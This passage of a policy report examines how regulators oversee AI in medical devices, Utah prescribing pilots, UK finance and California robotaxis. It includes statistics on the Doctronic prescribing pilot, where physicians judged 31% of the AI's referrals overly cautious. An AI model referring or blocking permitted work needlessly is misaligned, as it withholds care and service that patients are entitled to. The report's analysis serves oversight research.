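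Plans also leave out minor changes that never required an application. The maker only has to record these in its quality system, but changing the plan itself generally requires an application. The FDA therefore reviews the rules for updating a device, while the maker itself runs the tests, keeps the records and decides whether an update has passed. If the maker later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

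If an update fails to meet the criteria, the plan should commit the maker to recording the failure and not implementing the update. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted test files. Because the maker investigates the cause itself, it could be tempted to blame the test too readily. Each repeat also gives an inadequate update another chance to pass by luck.

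Makers must follow the plan's methods as well as its list of changes. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker carries out a listed change but has to use a different standard for the correct answers than the plan specifies, so it needs a new application. If a maker departs from its plan and releases the update anyway, the device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The FDA may then seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

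If a new version fails its test, it isn't released, but the old version stays in hospitals, even if the maker started retraining because it had noticed drift. The FDA suggests that makers consider how they would respond to unexpected performance problems and when they would return to an earlier version, but it sets no error rate at which they must act.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that they must distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. Difficult cases may require a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version, together with a change plan, through the De Novo route in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA used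 the plan to produce a second version. IMVARIA is among the authors' affiliations, so the paper is partly the company's own account.

Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath). The system combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of the three extra inputs is missing, it uses version 1 alone. FDA guidance allows plans to include limited new types of input and gives age as an example. Adding a second network is a bigger change, but the guidance also allows changes to a model's architecture if the plan justifies them.

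Version 2 had to meet the same endpoints as version 1, with a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system classifies correctly. The plan also required a non-inferiority test to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more from version 1 on either measure. A 30% floor for sensitivity would be alarmingly low for a screening test, but it makes more sense for a tool that gives doctors extra evidence before a biopsy, provided they do not take a negative result to mean that the patient is healthy.

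The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients IMVARIA had used to validate version 1. The patients came from two American centres, and none had been in the training data. Eighty-three had IPF. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of the 300 cases.

| All 300 patients | Endpoint | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
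| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

On balance, version 2 found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for the change were −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points for sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 for specificity, so version 2 passed the non-inferiority test. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish that version 2 is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge this but also write that version 2 improves diagnosis.

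The results are less certain for thin-slice CT scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant to read, because only 137 patients had them. Version 2's specificity in this group was 84.5%, with a confidence interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true figure could be below the 80% floor that applied to the whole cohort. Among patients whose lung capacity was still nearly normal, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the extra information did not help with early disease.

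Reusing the cohort made the test cheap and fairly sensitive, because any difference between the versions had to come from the software, not the patients. But each time a maker tests on the same patients, it learns something about them and may come to favour updates that happen to suit those patients. The data also came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The test is therefore good evidence that version 2 does about as well as version 1 on those patients, but much weaker evidence of how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. The FDA suggests that makers explain how they will handle repeated use of test data and how newer data will complement or replace the old. IMVARIA could reduce both problems by adding a batch of recent patients at each update.

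### Why so few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They published the count in *JAMA Health Forum*, and Eglovitch (2026) describes it in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Dabek and colleagues also found that 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four were reported by 72%. The others may have included the missing elements in their confidential applications, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the public documents, but a hospital can't judge an update against a plan it can't read. Of the plans that described how the maker would notify users, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, which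 a radiologist who has used a product for a year is unlikely to reread. Only 30% included writing to users directly.

Timing probably explains part of the low uptake. Congress passed section 515C only days before the period began, and the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and issued the final guidance only in December 2024. Many of the counted devices must have been far along in development by then. If timing is the main reason, the share should have risen sharply by 2025, but a single figure for all three years cannot show whether it did.

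Many makers may also have little use for a plan, because it helps only with changes that are large enough to need a new application and predictable enough to describe years ahead. Suppose that writing a plan adds two months to the first application and saves five months on every later update that fits it. A maker that expects one large update, with a 30% chance that it will fit, can expect to save only 1.5 months, which is less than the plan adds. With three such updates, the expected saving is 4.5 months, which is more than the plan adds.

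A plan can also complicate the first approval, because the FDA has to be satisfied with every modification in the plan as well as with the device. If it finds problems with the plan that the maker can't resolve, it may refuse to authorise the device until the maker withdraws the plan. A small company in a hurry to start selling might therefore leave the plan out. Dabek and colleagues found that the process was generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience, which counts against this explanation. But their study covered only authorised plans, so it left out companies that gave up on a plan or never tried to get one authorised.

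Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible "missed opportunity" and think that unidentified barriers remain. Researchers could gauge the size of that opportunity by counting how many of the other 751 devices later needed new applications for changes that a plan could have covered. If few did, patients would be losing very little from low uptake.

### Monitoring devices in use

The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates under an approved plan. A maker's monitoring plan "may include" monitoring in real use, and if it doesn't, the maker should be ready to explain why that is unnecessary. This only mildly encourages monitoring in real use, and it applies only to the few devices with an approved update plan. All device makers must report adverse events, but those reports are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in performance.

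If a chest X-ray model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, each miss still looks like the errors the maker disclosed from the start, so nobody can tell which misses are the extra ones. A doctor might report a single dramatic failure, but the decline is not an event that anyone can report. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review, led by Babic, of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness, and recommended that makers provide quarterly updates on drift and stability.

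Afdideh and colleagues point out that American and European rules leave makers to work out which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, and at what threshold. Their software framework, AEGIS, turns these choices into explicit rules. After each batch of new patient data, it retrains the model and tests the new candidate on a fixed set of patients. It then approves the candidate to replace the current model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. AEGIS separately checks whether the current model is still safe by looking for drift and falling performance, and it may raise an alarm. In the worst case, it rejects the candidate and raises an alarm at the same time, which leaves the hospital with a model that may be unsafe and no replacement.

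The researchers first tried AEGIS on a model for detecting sepsis, using public data from two hospitals. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. AEGIS rejected candidate models with a sensitivity below 65% and normally sent them for review if they fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. With ordinary data from one hospital, it approved the model in all six rounds. The researchers then constructed five more batches to trigger particular decisions, and AEGIS made those decisions. This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good.

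One pair of decisions suggests that the rules need work. AEGIS sent a candidate with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinicians for review, but approved the next one, at 69.7%, while raising an alarm about the model already in use. According to the researchers' comparison, the second candidate would also have gone to review without the alarm system. They argue that a risk in the current model strengthens the case for deploying an acceptable replacement. That is reasonable if the replacement is clearly better, but clinicians would surely want to review it first.

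A separate test used real differences between the two hospitals. AEGIS gives each batch of patients a drift score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.30 counts as minor drift.

| Patients per batch | Average score for the second hospital | Batches that reached 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |

Batches from the original hospital scored about 0.001 on average at all three sizes and never caused a false alarm. The scores therefore separated the two hospitals perfectly with only 100 patients, but the threshold was too high to make use of this. A lower threshold would have caught the change sooner, though one chosen from two hospitals might cause false alarms elsewhere. Scores from the second hospital never came near 0.90, the level AEGIS requires before drift can contribute to an alarm.

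The other main test, of a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, exposed a problem with fixed benchmarks. AEGIS rejected any candidate that scored worse on the benchmark than the last released model, which had scored 0.742 on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. One rejected candidate scored 0.707 on the benchmark but 0.931 on newly arrived scans. If a hospital's patients had come to resemble those in the new scans, the benchmark might have blocked the model that suited them better. Fibresolve's reused cohort could cause the same problem.

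AEGIS can also miss some changes, because its drift score covers only the model's inputs. If doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, the same measurements could lead to a different diagnosis without changing the score. The system also depends on experts to supply reliable diagnoses for the new data, and such diagnoses are often scarce. The researchers did not measure how much staff time the system would need. All the tests used past data, so nobody yet knows how well AEGIS would work in a hospital.

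Makers have little reason to adopt such a system unless someone requires it, and people disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to require it. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the agency to report, within 90 days of the passage of its 2026 budget, on its powers to monitor performance and patient safety after deployment. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think the existing powers are adequate. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It has also contracted with ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, for a surveillance system. To detect gradual decline, any such system would have to count the cases a device gets right as well as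 its failures, because an error rate can't be calculated from failures alone.

### Generative AI devices

Generative AI makes planned changes and monitoring harder. A tool that answers patients' questions in free text can be wrong in many ways, so a single figure for sensitivity is not enough to judge an update. If the device maker built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, it cannot easily list that company's future changes in a plan and may not know about them in advance. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the agency gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, a status intended to speed up development and review.

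In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. In the paper, the FDA proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis would rank low on independence, and a system that orders treatment by itself would rank high on both measures.

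RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence a maker must provide. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber's members include device makers, hospitals and companies that supply general-purpose models, so its comments have to accommodate businesses that may want to pass responsibility to one another.

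Groups representing healthcare providers argue that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is more convincing for testing before sale, since few hospitals could test a large model thoroughly, than for monitoring. Developers can compare results across many hospitals, but only if the hospitals record what happened to their patients and share the data. A rule that put the whole duty on developers would still need to require some cooperation from hospitals.

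The Congressional Research Service also mentions a more radical suggestion, to regulate generative AI more like a healthcare provider than a device. The FDA has not yet chosen an approach, and its record suggests a decision could take years. It published its first discussion paper on change plans in April 2019 and its final guidance in December 2024. At the same pace, final guidance on generative AI devices would arrive in 2032.

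## Live trials under a regulator's supervision in Utah and the UK

Utah used a regulatory sandbox to let one company's AI renew prescriptions and another's write new ones while the FDA was still deciding how to judge generative AI devices. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time. In return, the company accepts limits, gives the regulator data, and can lose the relief if the trial goes badly.

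Sandboxes are meant to give lawmakers evidence that existing law can prevent them from getting. If only licensed people may authorise a prescription, a company can't lawfully let its AI do so, however well the AI did in tests. Lawmakers then can't see how it performs with real patients, which they would want to know before changing the law.

### What Utah's AI office can do

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office cannot relax a rule alone. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, and for medicine that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time. The office must audit participants during that time. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule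 for everyone.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing law applies to the company again. The FDA, by comparison, may have to ask a court to stop the sale of a device. Utah's relief covers only enforcement by the state, so patients can still sue and the FDA keeps its own authority.

The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, whose app supports teenagers' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company got 30 days to correct any case in which the app entered conversations that legally require a licensed therapist.

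### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent lab tests. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The AI may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

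The Division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. That is hard to reconcile with the AI office's assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

Utah's prescribing pilots all receive permission in stages, and their progress is measured by the number of cases. The table includes Legion Health, whose chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion's thresholds come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The stages for Nolla Health's acne pilot come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and its pass mark comes from the AI office.

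| Pilot | Physician approves each case first | Physician reviews each case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% each month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Samples, and audits after incidents | Over 98%, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample | 95%, with no missed hard stops |

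Doctronic's agreement lists several benchmarks but sets no passing score for any of them. One is the share of requests the AI approves. Another, in the last phase, is how quickly a renewal reaches the pharmacy. A company could improve both by approving requests more readily, so they measure convenience better than safety.

The office now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can pass the first gate, and it must still approve the move. The old count pooled all 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug, and a good record with blood-pressure pills could have let the AI advance with blood thinners too. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

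Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months of results, which the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

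If Legion measures agreement in the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would meet its first threshold. Legion is allowed at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases, and a 9% disagreement rate would produce more than twenty. The 97% figure also rests on a lenient standard, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician accepts it. If a renewal is unsafe and each physician, working independently, has an 80% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Nolla's first stage requires two physicians to approve each prescription, so under the same assumptions the chance that an unsafe one is approved is 0.2² = 4%.

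Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). That is encouraging, though physicians who agree can all overlook the same problem. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

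The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was still checking every renewal, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials also complained that the Board had acted outside a public meeting. The physician checks are a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but they don't settle whether the later phases are safe. Without published pass marks, outsiders also can't tell what would count as missing a benchmark.

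Relations have improved since then. The Board and the office now have a joint working group, and the office has asked the Board to help it assess about 40 new proposals. The office has also strengthened the pilot's requirements on health records and continuity of care.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wants Utah to keep requiring physicians to approve the AI's recommendations before they take effect, until independent evidence shows that the AI is safe without this check. It argues that how often physicians agree with the AI is not enough to show this, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If physicians approve whatever the AI recommends, agreement will rise without patients being any safer. Utah could test for this by having physicians decide a random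 share of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which addresses part of the College's complaint.

Doctronic's defenders reasonably compare the AI with current practice, in which, according to the company's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions may catch problems that current practice misses, but the pilot would have to compare patients' health under both arrangements to find out. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then.

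Outside security testers tried to make the system misbehave, a practice known as red teaming, and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops address the most obvious motive for an attack, but the assurance about typical users doesn't cover a patient who lies to get an unsuitable drug. After the first phase, no physician would see that patient's request before the pharmacy did.

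Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the contract for leaving Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). The office answers that patients keep all their legal remedies and that companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. But those remedies are weaker while it is unclear whom a court would hold liable, and Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

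Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so might spare patients needless referrals, but the earlier cases would then be evidence about a more cautious version of the system. Doctronic's agreement allows for regular updates and does not restart the count after them. A predetermined change control plan of the kind the FDA authorises would at least require the company to test the new version against fixed criteria.

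### Nolla Health's first 500 patients

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI recommends a treatment. It can choose only from topical medicines such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It automatically blocks or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

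By the rule of three, a trial of 100 patients with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%, which would still allow 300 failures if Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people. With 500 patients and no failures, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 failures. The 95% standard is less strict than requiring no failures, since five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it. That result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

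The requirement of no missed hard stops tests the AI only on patients it should have stopped, so it is less strict than it sounds. If 5 of the first 100 patients fall into that group and the AI stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because an AI with that miss rate would stop all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Even after 500 patients, with 25 such cases and no misses, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Nolla can test fixed rules far more thoroughly on invented patients before launch, but those tests reveal less about how often real patients forget, misunderstand or conceal something.

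Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases without an error would support a much lower limit on the error rate, about 0.03%, if they resembled Nolla's real patients and the testers knew the right answers. KSL's report doesn't include an error rate for these cases.

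These numbers would be alarming for a drug that could kill someone within a day, but they are easier to defend for acne creams because a patient can usually stop using one that irritates the skin. The AI office likewise asks for more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach sends the pilot back to the first stage, so physicians must again review every prescription. Nolla must report any such incident within 24 hours. The office and the Division can also change or end the pilot at their own discretion. Doctronic's agreement does not automatically return the pilot to an earlier stage. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate.

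A gradual decline is not on the office's list of events that send a pilot back, so it would have to show up in the regular checks. Bruce describes weekly samples for Nolla's last stage, but the office's general answer on these pilots refers to monthly samples of at least 10%. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and six are wrong. The chance that a 10% sample misses all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The weekly check-ins with patients may reveal some errors sooner, if patients can notice them.

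The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla improves on the office's agreement with Doctronic in several ways. Its 12-month period begins when patients can first use the AI, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, more than two months before launch. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and provides for outside auditors to receive anonymised patient data. Nolla's pilot is too recent to have results comparable to Doctronic's at five months.

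### AI Live Testing at the Financial Conduct Authority

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started AI Live Testing in October 2025. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, along with smaller firms such as Snorkl (Fintech News). They worked on uses such as financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*.

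A second group began testing in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. Their projects include investment guidance, money-laundering checks and "agentic payments", in which an AI makes payments for a customer. The trials take place in a controlled setting but involve real customers.

Each firm brings a system that is nearly ready for the market. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help the firm work out how to evaluate the system, manage its risks and monitor it in use. In *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (Towers, 2026), the FCA says it wants to help firms get past "POC paralysis", in which promising proofs of concept never reach customers. The regulator also gets an early look at what firms are about to release.

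AI Live Testing gives firms advice but no exemption from the rules. Nassr and Mueller (2026) write in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that existing financial requirements generally apply whatever technology a firm uses. The difficulty is often knowing how to comply. Many firms and supervisors struggle, for example, to explain what a "human in the loop" should do in practice or to choose a threshold for fairness. In Utah, Doctronic needs permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, so the state can stop it by ending the agreement. A UK bank that leaves AI Live Testing loses the advice but no legal permission, so the FCA would have to use its ordinary powers to stop the bank's system.

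The second group should finish testing by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders can see who took part and what they tried, but not whether customers were better off or how many systems failed. The evaluation would be much more useful if it covered abandoned projects as well as successful ones.

### From a trial to a general rule

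The FCA can pass on lessons without changing the law. It has promised a report on good and poor practice in AI, which is also meant to help firms outside the programme, according to The Paypers (2026). This spreads the lessons quickly, but a firm that finds the advice inconvenient may be slow to follow it.

Utah's route is slower and has a deadline. The AI office reports to the legislature each year and may recommend new laws. It is considering four models for permanent rules on medical AI:

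- an AI that works under a physician's supervision
- a licence that the AI earns through FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" monitored by the state
- approval based on structured clinical trials
- oversight throughout the system's life, including checks for drift

An agreement can last no more than three years, so lawmakers eventually have to change the rule or let the service stop. This prevents a temporary exemption from becoming permanent by default, but by then thousands of patients may depend on the service, and lawmakers may find it hard to let it end.

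Success in a trial may not carry over to general use, because both the companies and their customers are volunteers. Suppose the AI makes mistakes with 0.2% of patients who have simple medical histories and 3% of those with complicated ones. If only 2% of the trial's patients have complicated histories, the overall error rate is about 0.26%. If that share rises to 20% when the service becomes widely available, the error rate nearly triples to 0.76%, even though the AI hasn't changed.

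The companies that apply may also be more careful than those that would later operate under a general rule, and they may behave well only until the final review, as in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's merger model. A general rule would therefore need its own continuing checks, even if every pilot succeeded.

Regulators can reduce the problem by deliberately recruiting harder cases and reporting results separately for each group. Utah already counts Doctronic's prescriptions by drug group, and it could also count them by patient group. Fadul hopes Nolla will one day treat patients as young as 13. Results from 500 adults would be weak evidence about teenagers, so the count for teenagers should start from zero.

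## Permits, crash reports and suspensions for driverless cars

California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014, and it has restricted both of the companies that built large robotaxi services there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

### California's ladder of permits

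In California, a company first tests with a safety driver, then with nobody behind the wheel, and finally applies for a deployment permit, which lets it offer the cars to the public. Under the rules announced in the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Utah's prescribing pilots also widen permission in stages, but based on the number of patients instead of miles. As of 23 October 2026, the California DMV listed 26 companies as allowed to test with a safety driver.

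These permits cover the driving. To carry passengers, a robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own stages, with free pilot rides first and paid rides later. The 2026 rules do not change the Commission's requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A paid driverless service therefore needs approval from both agencies, and either can stop it.

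Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only rates above about 60 per million miles, at 95% confidence. Human drivers in cities have roughly three or four injury crashes per million miles, so the test can't rule out that a car is fifteen times as dangerous as a human driver.

The DMV therefore relies more on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to address the safety of its hardware, software, AI, cybersecurity and operations, and allows the DMV to consult outside experts. To approve the application, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

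A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the company has to update its safety case, drive another 25,000 test miles and get an amended permit before making any of seven kinds of change. These include moving to a new area or type of road, adding a vehicle model, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The company can replace the driving software without approval, as long as the cars keep to the approved places, hours and conditions. California relies on oversight after the update, whereas the FDA would expect the maker of an X-ray model to have a significant retraining authorised, either in advance or at the time.

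Companies with deployment permits report their miles to the California DMV every quarter, along with system failures and cars that got stuck. They also send the DMV their federal crash reports, which it can combine with the miles to work out crash rates. The DMV has dropped its best-known statistic, the number of "disengagements", or times a test car's automated driving was switched off. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters had argued that companies were putting effort into reporting routine handovers that had nothing to do with safety.

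Police and the public are two newer sources of evidence from outside the company. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car was endangering people. The DMV can also demand information about incidents it learns of from the public, including from videos posted online.

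If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can restrict a permit immediately, for example by cutting the fleet size, barring the cars from a type of road or requiring a test driver in each car. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

### What Washington requires

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale. The standards cover things like brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has encouraged makers of automated cars to write voluntary safety self-assessments, but Covington notes that the agency does not approve or comment on them. NHTSA relies mostly on collecting crash reports, investigating defects and overseeing recalls after cars go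 on sale.

The crash reports come from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. It covers crashes in which a fully automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under a human's supervision, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the current version, companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. They report other crashes of automated cars monthly.

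Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days to reduce the burden of reporting and concentrate on safety-critical information. The extra time helps companies get the facts right, and for most crashes the delay matters little. But if a new software version has a serious fault, the rest of the fleet may be driving with it for those five days.

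California has guarded against further cuts to federal reporting by requiring companies to keep filing reports to the June 2025 standard even if NHTSA withdraws the order. The state may not be able to keep all of its own requirements, however. Covington thinks federal law may override some of the vehicle design rules, and politicians in Washington and Sacramento have promised to undo the regulations.

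The order's bigger gap is that it covers only crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the order doesn't require its operator to report it.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed.

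On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. The DMV later said that the video ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full recording but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The staff knew about the dragging and did not bring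 it up.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision.

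The penalties came much later. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

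Losing its permits and the regulators' trust did the company far more damage than the fines, which add up to about $2.1 million, too little to have ended it. Other companies therefore have a strong reason to be candid, provided they expect to be caught if they aren't.

But the DMV caught Cruise partly by luck. It took 22 days to suspend the permits, and for the first half of that time it did not have the full video from the car's cameras. Cruise held the recording. If no other agency had seen the rest of the video, the DMV might have gone on treating the crash as one that a human driver had caused and a robotaxi had failed to avoid.

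The 2026 rules close only part of this gap. The DMV can demand video and can suspend a company for misleading statements in any submission, including routine data reports. Every car must carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. But the dragging happened after the collision, and the rule does not guarantee that footage from that period will exist if the DMV asks for it.

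### Recalling software

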